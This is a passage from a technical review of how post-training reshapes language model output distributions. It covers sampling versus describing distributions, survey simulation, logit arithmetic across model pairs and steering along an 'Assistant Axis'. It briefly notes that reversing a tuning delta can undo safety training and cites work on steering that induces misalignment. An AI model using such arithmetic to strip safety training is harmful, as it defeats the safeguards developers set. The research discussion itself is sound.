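| 1 to 5 with equal chances | The same number in 94% of calls |

The instruction did affect the output. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages of A and B, the model switched from always choosing A to always choosing B. In the fourth row, it followed the ban on 2, 3 and 4 but not the request for equal chances. The model seems to use the stated distribution to pick the single best answer.

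They then tried ten prompts on five targets: equal chances for the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 split, a two-peaked target (40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40%) and a skewed one (50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10%). Eight of the prompts still asked for one outcome per call. For example, one told the model about its measured failure, one named the bias and told the model to counteract it, and one showed 20 outcomes in the right proportions. Among these eight, the mean TV distance from the targets was 0.52 with the plain request and 0.43 with the best of the other seven. Always giving the most likely outcome would score 0.54, so these prompts achieved very little.

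One prompt told the model to sample by writing down the cumulative probabilities, drawing a number between 0 and 1, and looking up the matching outcome. This algorithm is correct, but the model had to make up the number itself. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.70 means A. The model's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so they all corresponded to A.

The other two prompts asked the model to describe the distribution, and both had a mean TV distance of 0.03. One requested the probabilities in JSON, and a program then drew 200 outcomes from them. 200 draws from the exact targets would differ from them by about 0.04 on average, so the stated probabilities may have been exactly right.

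The other prompt asked for a list of 20 outcomes in one call. The lists for any one target had almost the same order every time, and the coin lists tended to alternate between heads and tails, so the model was laying out the proportions rather than drawing at random. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to one outcome, the failure returned in full.

They repeated the test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The lists were never more than 0.05 from the target, while single outcomes were more than 0.20 away in 21 of 25 cases. GPT-5.4 was the best at producing single outcomes, but its mean distance was still 0.29.

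### Base models miss the targets too

Jang and colleagues ran the plain request on the base and tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows TV distances from the target.

| Target | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 tuned | Mistral v0.3 base | Mistral v0.3 tuned | Qwen2.5 base | Qwen2.5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, 1 to 5 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
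| 70/30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Two-peaked | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Skewed | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Mean, including a fair coin | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were closer on average in every family, but they missed both of the uneven five-way targets by 0.30 or more. Ignoring the prompt and picking every option with equal probability would give a mean distance of about 0.18 on this panel, and by that measure the base models were no better than an even guess. They did follow the 70/30 instruction to some extent, coming closer than an even split, which would be 0.20 away. But much of their advantage comes from spreading their answers out, which suits a panel where two of the five targets are uniform.

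The base and tuned models also got different prompts. The base models' prompts had three worked examples before the question, because base models don't reliably follow bare instructions, while the tuned models got the request in their chat template with no examples. The difference in prompts explains only part of the gap. In a separate experiment on scaling the weight changes, the tuned Qwen model got the base model's prompt, and its mean distance was still 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the base model.

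Two further results link the failure to post-training. In the OLMo 2 lineage, the mean distance rose at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining didn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further from the same base model on trillions of tokens of non-instruction data, had a mean distance of 0.17.

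Base models can also describe distributions. When Jang and colleagues asked both versions of Llama 3.1 8B for lists of 20 outcomes, the base version's lists had a mean distance of 0.08 and the tuned version's 0.06. So the gap between describing and sampling exists before post-training, which widens it by making sampling worse.

### Restating the prompt

A model that reads "A 70%, B 30%" and answers with a JSON object containing 0.7 and 0.3 has only copied two numbers. The synthetic tests are good evidence that tuned models can't produce single outcomes in requested proportions, but very weak evidence that the models have kept any knowledge of distributions. Jang and colleagues accept that describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it, but argue that many applications depend on sampling.

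When a base model's samples miss the target distribution, a tuned model that describes the target accurately cannot also match the base model. On the two-peaked target, the tuned Llama model's lists were at a TV distance of 0.10 from the target, while the base model's sampled answers were at 0.33. By the triangle inequality, the lists were at least 0.23 from the base model's answers.

### Opinion surveys

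Survey questions are a better test because the answer isn't in the prompt. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, each with a five-point answer scale, and compared GPT-4o's answers with the distribution of real responses.

Standard silicon sampling gave the model 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party, and pooled one answer from each. The pooled answers had a mean TV distance of 0.46 from Pew's data. Asking the model once, with no persona, for the population's distribution of answers gave a distance of 0.22. Verbalized sampling did about as well (0.23).

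The personas might have been a poor match for the people who answered each question. To check this, Jang and colleagues drew new personas for each question from its actual respondents, using Pew's survey weights. The distance was 0.48, not significantly different from the first result. They also looked at the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, a selection biased against describing. Even on these, the descriptions were closer to Pew's data than the pooled answers were (0.34 against 0.49).

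Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the 100 questions. The tuned Qwen2.5, for instance, had a distance of 0.24 when describing and 0.53 when sampling. Describing also gave lower distances than sampling for all three models on 24 other Pew questions with two to four options, but by smaller margins.

This is much stronger evidence of knowledge than the synthetic tasks, but the comparison is with human answers, not the base model. Pew publishes its results, so some of them may have been in a model's pretraining data, and the model could report them like any other statistic.

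Describing a distribution also solves only part of the survey researcher's problem. It gives the distribution of answers to one question, from which a program can draw as many simulated answers as needed. But a real respondent's answers to different questions are correlated, and drawing each answer from a separate description would lose those correlations.

### Earlier evidence

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had already found the gap on three sets of questions. Two came from existing opinion surveys, one in the United States and one across countries, and the third came from asking 346 people how likely they were to read various books. They asked models to answer as a particular group, such as Democrats, and compared three ways of getting a distribution: having the model describe it, having the model simulate 30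 answers in one call, and reading the next-token probabilities over the answer letters. The figures are mean TV distances from the human answers.

| Model | Description | 30 answers in one call | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |

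An even guess across the options scored 0.363, so the descriptions contained information about the groups. The token probabilities did worse than an even guess because they concentrated on one or two options. This hurts the score even when the model picks the right option, since always giving the group's true most common answer would score 0.71.

The strings of 30 answers were 9% to 44% further from the human data than the descriptions were. Some of this error is unavoidable, because even 30 perfect random draws would miss by 0.115 on average. This comparison is also milder than the one by Jang and colleagues, since a string written in one call is closer to a list than to 30 separate calls.

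Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate the same distributions for the US survey and book questions. The workers' distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's descriptions, so the best models were slightly better than people at estimating what other people think. Meister and colleagues consider this a weak basis for replacing surveys.

Coin flips and die rolls show the same gap. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) report in *Flipping Against All Odds* that models can describe the target probabilities but produce heavily biased outcomes. As a remedy, they prompt the model to perform rejection sampling, a standard algorithm that draws candidates from a simple distribution and keeps or discards each one so that the kept ones follow the target. Here too, the prompt states the target distribution.

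### Nine behavioural tasks, with exceptions

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison on nine tasks built from records of economic games and a personality questionnaire. It measures error with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. For most general-purpose models, descriptions of the population were more accurate than pooled answers about individuals. In single-round games, where the scale runs from 0 to 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 5.4 for descriptions and 21.3 for pooled answers.

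The exceptions help explain the gap. Three of the tasks ask how people answered a questionnaire item but give the model different amounts of information about each person. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, where lower is better and resampling the human data alone gives an error of about 0.26:

| What the model knows about each person | Error of pooled answers | Error of description |
|---|---|---|
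| Demographics | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Their answers to earlier items | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Their answers to all 49 other items | 0.34 | 0.39 |

In the last task, 12 of the 13 general-purpose models with results for both methods did better with pooled answers. A plausible reason is that each prompt describes a different person in detail, so a model that always gives its single best guess will still produce varied answers. With only six demographic facts, the answers are much less predictable, so always giving the best guess makes the population look too uniform. The other exception is harder to explain this way. When the task was to guess people's ages from five personality scores, 11 of the 13 models also did better with pooled answers, even though those scores probably reveal little about age.

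Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments, had the opposite gap, sampling better than it described on all nine tasks. Huang and colleagues ranked it second of the 20 models on pooled answers, but last of the 17 they tested on descriptions. Its simulated people varied almost as much as real ones, with 93% of the human standard deviation, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. A model can therefore sample a population fairly well while describing it badly, though the other models trained on behavioural data gave mixed results.

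### Damaged read-out or ordinary knowledge

The accuracy of descriptions can be explained in two ways. In the first, the base model's distribution survives post-training, which damages only the step that turns the distribution into a single answer. Jang and colleagues favour a version of this, arguing that the knowledge is present in the base model and that post-training collapses the output of each call. In the second, the model holds facts about populations in the same way that it holds facts about geography. It can state that about 60% of a group agrees with something, but this needn't be related to the probability the base model would give to "agree" as the next token.

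The best evidence for a damaged read-out comes from GPT-4's token probabilities. When Meister and colleagues rescaled them with a temperature, their distance from human answers fell from 0.550 to 0.273, which is close to the 0.229 for GPT-4's own descriptions and well below the distance for a uniform guess. The token probabilities therefore contained much of the information in a sharpened form. But rescaling barely helped Llama 3 70B, whose distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. Jang and colleagues also found that varying the wording and option order between calls moves a model's pooled answers towards its own description, as expected if both draw on the same information.

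Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, provide evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. They asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, and compared the token probabilities with the distributions the models described. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of the questions. Sharpening preserves the order of the answers, so a description that only undid it would always have the same top answer as the token probabilities. Some of the disagreement could come from the wording, since the two methods need different instructions.

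The two methods' top answers were about equally close to the most common human answer, so describing did better by matching the shape of the distribution more closely. Liu and colleagues measured entropy on a scale from 0 (all the probability on one answer) to 1 (an even spread). Across six models and three sets of questions, the average was 0.32 for token probabilities, 0.75 for human answers and 0.85 for descriptions. Descriptions are therefore somewhat too flat, which can make a model look better informed than it is. When OLMo 3.1 32B described answers with no country specified, Mongolia's answers were the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolia's answers being nearly uniform.

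Ordinary knowledge seems to explain the survey results better than access to the base distribution does. It accounts for the disagreement over top answers and for the crowd workers doing nearly as well as the models by guessing. It also explains why descriptions can be accurate about people even where a base model's next-token probabilities wouldn't be. Both explanations could hold, since the model probably learned its facts about populations in pretraining too. But describing would be a way to recover the base distribution only if the model had access to that distribution.

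A direct test would use questions on which the base model's answer probabilities differ clearly from the human data, for example because the base model favours whichever option comes first. The first explanation would gain support if the tuned model's description reproduced the base model's error, and the second if it matched the human data. Jang and colleagues ran both versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the synthetic targets but reported survey results only for the tuned one.

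## Adding and subtracting logits across model pairs

Developers often release a model in several sizes but sometimes publish base versions of only the smaller ones. It may then be possible to estimate the missing large base model by measuring how post-training changed a small model's logits and subtracting that change from the large tuned model's logits. Researchers have mostly studied the opposite operation, adding the small model's change to a large base model, which works fairly well on benchmarks. Nobody seems to have published a test of the subtraction against a known base model.

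### The behaviour delta

The behaviour delta is a tuned model's log-probability for a token minus its base model's, in the same context:

$$\delta(y)=\ln\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y)-\ln\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

If post-training raised a token's probability from 0.40 to 0.80, its delta is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it cut another token's probability from 0.25 to 0.05, that delta is about −1.61. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses the same quantity to work out what fine-tuning taught a model, by collecting the tokens whose logits changed most across many texts.

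Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Small Language Models*, introduced emulated fine-tuning, which adds a small pair's delta to the log-probabilities of a large base model. In terms of probabilities, this means multiplying by a ratio:

$$\tilde\pi_{L,\text{tuned}}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{L,\text{base}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_{S,\text{tuned}}(y)}{\pi_{S,\text{base}}(y)}$$

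$L$ and $S$ stand for large and small, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In their example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but the wrong one. The large base model gives the right city a higher probability than the wrong one, but also gives a high probability to his year of birth. The ratio between the small models is higher for places than for years, so the product is highest for the right city.

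Mitchell and colleagues justify the formula by noting that, at the optimum under a KL penalty, an answer's delta equals its reward divided by $\beta$, up to a constant. They also point out that any tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely $\beta$ times its own delta, even if its developer never used reinforcement learning. This is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why a 7-billion-parameter model's delta should suit a model ten times larger. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) explicitly assumes that the change in the small model's distribution approximates the change that tuning would cause in the large one.

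### How well adding the delta works

Mitchell and colleagues tested the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families on 512 prompts, using GPT-4 to rate the answers' helpfulness and count factual errors. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, the large base model with the small delta scored 0.67 for factuality but only about 0.30 for helpfulness. The combination benefited from the large base model's better knowledge, but the small delta did much less than the large one to make answers helpful.

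Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call the same operation proxy-tuning and apply it to logits, which gives the same result as using log-probabilities because the two differ by a constant that the softmax removes. They added the difference between the 7B Llama 2 chat and base models' logits to the 70B base model's logits and compared the result with the 70B chat model.

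| Score, in % | 70B base | 70B base plus 7B delta | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate on open-ended instructions) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM (school mathematics) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen (toxic outputs, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers that are informative and true | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

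Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap on average (the last column, calculated from their scores, averages 87%), but the individual figures vary widely. The small chat model closes about 76% of the gap without any arithmetic, with scores of 82.5, 23.0, 0.0, 55.9 and 81.3. All of these scores come from greedy answers, so they are weak evidence about probabilities.

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning in a follow-up, *RAST*. They used Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base models. They added the logit differences between a smaller trained model and its base to the logits of the 32B base model, then measured how much of the accuracy gain from training the 32B model itself they could reproduce. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the 14B pair reproduced 84.8% of the gain and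 the 7B pair reproduced 63.4%. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the 7B pair reproduced only 34.5%.

### Running the formula backwards

For recovery, we have the large tuned model and want the large base model. Subtracting the small delta gives an estimate:

$$\hat\pi_{L,\text{base}}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{L,\text{tuned}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_{S,\text{base}}(y)}{\pi_{S,\text{tuned}}(y)}$$

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) notes that swapping the two small models in this way reverses the effect of tuning, which can include safety training.

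The invented example below has three possible next tokens. The estimate uses only the middle three rows of probabilities, and the first row is the distribution we are trying to recover.

| | A | B | C | TV from large base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large base (hidden) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Large tuned | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Small tuned | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Small base | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
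| Small base ÷ small tuned | 0.50 | 2.33 | 5.00 | |
| Estimate of large base | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Multiplying the large tuned model's probabilities by the ratios gives 0.450, 0.187 and 0.100. These sum to 0.737, and dividing each by that sum gives the last row. The TV distance from the true base model falls from 0.40 to 0.11.

However, the small base model on its own is only 0.10 away, so in this example the arithmetic does slightly worse than using that model unchanged. Any test of the method should include this comparison. The formula is also equivalent to multiplying the small base model's probabilities by the ratio between those of the two tuned models. The large model therefore contributes only its differences from the small one after tuning, and the method depends on whether those differences resemble the ones between the two base models.

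The subtraction can also go too far. If the small pair's tuning had been stronger, so that the small tuned model gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the estimate would be 0.24, 0.44 and 0.32. This estimate has a higher entropy than the true base model (1.07 nats against 1.03), but its TV distance from that model is 0.26 and it ranks the tokens in the wrong order.

One could subtract only a fraction of the delta, but choosing the fraction is hard without the large base model. Liu and colleagues varied the equivalent setting in the forward direction between 0.2 and 2. Answers kept getting more truthful as the setting increased but were most informative at 0.4, so there was no single best value even by benchmark scores.

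### The error is the difference between the deltas

The error in the reversed formula has a simple form. The large tuned model's log-probability is the large base model's plus the large delta $\delta_L$. Subtracting the small delta $\delta_S$ therefore gives

$$\ln\hat\pi_{L,\text{base}}(y)=\ln\pi_{L,\text{base}}(y)+\big[\delta_L(y)-\delta_S(y)\big]-\ln Z$$

Recovery is exact if the two deltas differ by the same constant for every token, because normalizing by $Z$ cancels the constant. In the example, the large model's deltas are 0.59, −1.32 and −2.30, and the small model's are 0.69, −0.85 and −1.61. The differences are −0.11, −0.47 and −0.69, so the estimate multiplies the true probabilities by 0.90, 0.62 and 0.50 before rescaling. B and C come out too low because tuning suppressed them more strongly in the large model than in the small one.

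If all the differences lie within $R$ nats of one another, the TV distance of the estimate from the true base model is at most $\tanh(R/4)$. In the example, $R$ is 0.59 and the bound is 0.15. With $R=2$ the bound is 0.46, which is larger than the distance we started with. Calculating $R$ requires the large base model.

These errors also compound over successive tokens. If the same probabilities applied at 20 positions in a row, a run of 20 A's would be about 55 times as likely under the estimate as under the base model, and about 127,000 times as likely under the tuned model.

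### Why the deltas differ

Even an ideal training process would produce different deltas in models of different sizes. Suppose a developer trains both models with the same reward and the same KL penalty, and both reach the optimum. For whole answers, each model's delta is $r(y)/\beta$ minus a constant, so the two deltas cancel and the reversed formula is exact. But a sampler picks one token at a time, and at the optimum the delta of a next token $x$ is

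$$\delta(x)=\ln\sum_c \pi_{\text{base}}(c\mid x)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}+\text{constant}$$

where $c$ runs over the possible continuations. The sum depends on how well the base model would continue after $x$, and a large base model usually continues better than a small one.

Suppose one token begins a worked solution and another begins an apology that never leads to a correct answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\beta=0.5$. If the large base model would finish the solution correctly 80% of the time, training raises the log-odds of the first token over the second by ln 6.1, or 1.81. If the small base model would succeed only 20% of the time, training raises its log-odds by ln 2.3, or 0.82. Subtracting the small model's logit change from the large trained model's logits therefore leaves the odds of starting the solution about 2.7 times higher than in the large base model.

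Normalising over whole answers would avoid this, but it requires summing over every possible answer. Mitchell and colleagues call that sum intractable and normalise at each token as an approximation. The reversed formula would need the same approximation.

Experiments also show that deltas vary with model size. Ouyang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the deltas of different pairs and found that pairs with more similar deltas transferred more of the accuracy gain. On the MATH500 benchmark, the 32B base model gained 40% of the possible improvement from a 1.5B pair, 82% from a 7B pair and 95% from a 14B pair. The 1.5B pair may have done poorly partly because it was trained with a different prompt.

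*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) examines models from the same training project, SimpleRL-Zoo, and summarises the effect of reinforcement learning with a fitted slope. The slope was 1.00 at 1.5B, 2.00 at 7B, 2.19 at 14B and 2.30 at 32B. The same recipe had similar effects from 7B upwards but a different effect at 1.5B, although that comparison is less reliable because the 1.5B base model failed to stop on 78% of its outputs. For recovery, this suggests using the largest small pair available.

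The error could be much larger if the developer applied a stage of training only to the large model. If both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning but only the large one had reinforcement learning, subtracting the small model's delta would at best remove the effect of fine-tuning and leave all of the effect of reinforcement learning. That might do little damage at most positions, because the reasoning models in *Sparse but Critical* rarely diverged from their base model, but the estimate would still follow the reasoning model where the two diverge. Developers rarely publish enough about their pipelines for an outsider to know whether two model sizes had the same training.

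### Vocabularies and near-zero probabilities

Subtracting logits token by token requires all three models to have the same vocabulary. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoid this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte of text. Their algorithm finds the token sequences that could cover the text so far, groups them by the byte that would come next and adds up the probabilities in each group. They used this method to add the delta between the tuned and base 1B OLMo 2 models to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which uses a different tokeniser. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, while the small tuned model alone scored 51.9%.

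In principle, the same conversion would let someone subtract one family's delta from another family's tuned model. Although adding a foreign delta gives a base model some useful training, subtracting one would be an odd way to recover a base model, because it would subtract the effects of training the tuned model never had. The error would include every difference between the two developers' recipes.

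Near-zero probabilities are a more serious problem. Suppose a fourth token has a probability of 1 in 100 in the small base model, 1 in 100 million in the small tuned model, and 1 in 100,000 in the large tuned model. The ratio of the small models' probabilities is a million, so the token's weight before rescaling is 10, compared with 0.737 for A, B and C together. After rescaling, the estimate gives this token a probability of about 93%.

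Mitchell and colleagues worried about a similar effect in emulated fine-tuning, where the small base model's probability for a rare token appears in a denominator. They tried leaving the small tuned model's probabilities unchanged for tokens outside its most likely 95%. Factual errors per answer fell only slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289, and stricter cut-offs made them more frequent. The problem is probably worse when recovering a base model, because the denominator is then the small tuned model's probability, and post-training pushes some tokens' probabilities towards zero. Excluding unlikely tokens would prevent extreme ratios, but it would also exclude the answers that post-training suppressed, which a recovery method most needs to restore.

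Closed models pose a further difficulty because the method needs the large model's probability for every token. Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, but its interface returned only the top five log-probabilities and couldn't continue a partial answer, so they had to limit the test to multiple-choice questions with four possible answer tokens. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

### The nearest test to a held-out base model

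No published study seems to have subtracted a small pair's delta from a large tuned model and compared the result with a base model that the method didn't use. The closest is Yang's *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026), which tries to undo the damage that further training does to a model's predictions of ordinary web text. Yang's correction uses no small pair. It divides the logits by a temperature and adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each of the 4,096 most frequent tokens, regardless of context. Yang fitted it on web text and tested it on about a million tokens of other web text.

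An adjustment like this could also improve the base model's predictions by fitting the text better. Yang therefore fitted a correction to each base model too, and counted only the tuned model's extra gain. The table shows some of his 14 pairs. The loss gap is the tuned model's loss on the text minus its base model's loss, in nats per token.

| Tuned model | Loss gap | Recovered by token bonuses alone | Recovered with temperature too | Fitted temperature |
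|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.165 | 2% | 18% | 1.13 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after DPO | 0.329 | 4% | 34% | 1.26 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 0.354 | 4% | 36% | 1.28 |
| OLMo 2 1B Instruct | 0.423 | 6% | 23% | 1.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.050 | 10% | 29% | 1.08 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B Instruct | 0.114 | 1% | 4% | 1.05 |

The best result was 36%, so most of the change that post-training made to these predictions seems to depend on context. Yang cautions that a better fit might recover more. A small pair's delta varies with context, so it could do better than a fixed correction, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

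Yang simulated a small model and damaged it with random noise, without adding any artificial bias or temperature change, and the correction still recovered 29% of the loss. So a partial recovery doesn't imply that the correction reversed what training did.

One could run the missing test on the OLMo 2 models, whose developers released base and tuned versions at both 1B and 7B. The test would subtract the 1B delta from the 7B Instruct model's logits and compare the estimate with the real 7B base model at each position of some human-written text. The estimate would have to match the real model more closely than the 1B base model does, and more closely than the 7B Instruct model does at its best single temperature.

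### Conformative decoding

When the large base model is available, one can use it directly. Peeperkorn and colleagues propose conformative decoding, which guides a tuned model with its own base model while it generates. Unlike interpolating the two models' weights, it runs both networks and mixes their predictions:

$$\ln\tilde\pi(y)=\gamma\ln\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y)+(1-\gamma)\ln\pi_{\text{base}}(y)+\text{constant},\qquad y\in V$$

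$V$ is the smallest set of tokens that covers 95% of the tuned model's probability, and the sampler picks only from $V$. Peeperkorn and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in their experiments. They write that a higher $\gamma$ would increase diversity, but the printed formula gives the tuned model more weight as $\gamma$ rises, which should reduce diversity.

With the large models from the earlier example, $V$ contains A and B, since they cover 98% of the tuned model's probability. The mixture gives A about 0.81 and B about 0.19, so its TV distance from the base model is 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the tuned model. But C, which had a probability of 0.20 in the base model, now has none. Without the cut-off, the mixture would give A, B and C about 0.75, 0.17 and 0.07, at a distance of 0.25.

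Peeperkorn and colleagues found that mixing before the cut-off increased diversity more but often produced poor text. They prefer to add diversity only where the tuned model leaves room for it.

The formula keeps only a fraction $\gamma$ of the behaviour delta. *DeRaDiff* (2026) shows that, for image diffusion models, scaling the change in this way gives the model that training with a KL penalty of $\beta/\gamma$ would have produced. The same algebra applies to whole answers from a language model, so $\gamma=0.5$ corresponds roughly to doubling the penalty. The correspondence is not exact because conformative decoding normalises at each token and removes the tokens outside $V$.

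Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method on the story task they had used to measure the diversity gap, with the chat template in place. Diversity within each premise rose on all three measures for Gemma 2, Mistral, OLMo and OLMo 2 (p < 0.001). Llama 3.1 didn't improve, and it became significantly less diverse on the measure based on shared word sequences. It had lost the least diversity in post-training, so they suggest that the method may work best on models with a large diversity gap.

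They also pooled the stories from all premises and used embeddings to compare them with human stories. Precision is the share of generated stories that fall close to human stories, and recall is the share of human stories that fall close to generated ones. Recall rose for every model, including Llama 3.1, while precision stayed about the same or improved slightly, so the method added variety without an obvious loss of quality. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the gains modest, and no humans rated the stories.

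The conformative decoding experiments didn't measure how close the mixed probabilities were to the base model's. Doing so would be of little use for recovery, because anyone who can run the method already has the base model and can sample from it directly. The method is useful to someone who wants a tuned model that still follows instructions but repeats itself less.

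## Steering activations away from the assistant

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it generates, whereas logit arithmetic adjusts the predictions after the network has computed them. If post-training mostly moved the model towards an assistant character, subtracting an "assistant" vector might bring back the base model's behaviour. Tuned models stop writing as an assistant when researchers subtract such a vector, but the text they produce looks more like another character's than a base model's. No published study seems to have compared the steered model's probabilities with the base model's.

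### How steering works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. The output of each layer at each token is a list of several thousand numbers, the activation. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey, traces steering to work from 2023 that subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later work averages over many examples, which gives a more robust vector. To steer a model away from the assistant, one would:

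1. Collect a set of texts A, in which the model acts as the assistant, and a set B, in which it doesn't.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other.
4. Subtract a multiple of the resulting vector $v$ from the activation $h$ at that layer, at every token, while the model generates.

$$v=\bar h_A-\bar h_B,\qquad h'=h-\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

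The double bars denote the length of a vector, and $\alpha$ is the strength. With $\alpha=0.3$, the change is 30% as long as the activation. Averaging cancels whatever varies within each set, such as the topic, but $v$ includes any consistent difference between the sets, even one unrelated to being an assistant.

One could instead compute the steering vector by running the base and tuned models on the same prompts and averaging the difference in their activations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does this for models before and after a narrow fine-tuning and adds the vector to the original model's activations. The corresponding recovery method would subtract the vector from the tuned model's activations, but computing the vector requires the base model. Contrasting assistant with non-assistant text requires only the tuned model's weights. However, the tuned model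 usually writes the non-assistant text too, so the vector points from the assistant towards the tuned model's version of non-assistant text.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) contrasted the assistant with other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under each of five instructions per role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded the answers that a judge model found out of character, then averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

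The role vectors varied most along a similar direction in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were at one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were at the other. The average activation for the model's default answers was close to the consultant extreme. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as this default average minus the average of the role vectors.

They also looked for the axis in base models. They ran the tuned Gemma 2 27B's answers through the base version, and the main directions of variation in its activations closely matched the tuned model's. The top three had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 (1 means the same direction). So the base model already distinguishes these characters in much the same way, but this doesn't show how likely it is to write text like these answers.

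Steering gave more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had them continue openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end made the base models write more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining data, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

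This supports the idea that post-training reuses what the base model had. It also casts doubt on whether steering along the axis can recover the base model's distribution. A base model writes text from both ends of the axis, including plenty in the voice of consultants, so its distribution isn't at the end opposite the assistant.

### What steered models write

To see what lies in the other direction, Lu and colleagues gave the tuned models roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, the models often answered that they were an AI. The results of steering away from the assistant depended on the model:

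| Model | Moderate steering | Extreme steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Most likely to take on a new persona, split evenly between human and nonhuman | Mystical, poetic prose |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman personas, often with software-like names | Mystical, poetic prose |
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly human personas with invented life stories | Human life stories, shifting towards the mystical |

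Qwen, for example, answered as a software developer called Alex Carter with more than ten years' experience. These answers respond to the prompt and stay in a conversation. A base model given the same text might do the same, or it might continue with more questions or a list of role descriptions.

The mystical prose looks like a new form of mode collapse. Lu and colleagues print five steered answers from Llama, in the roles of researcher, planner, moderator, engineer and economist, and four contain the word "tapestry". Three of the five from Gemma also contain it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common this wording is, but base models probably wouldn't answer such different prompts in the same ornate style.

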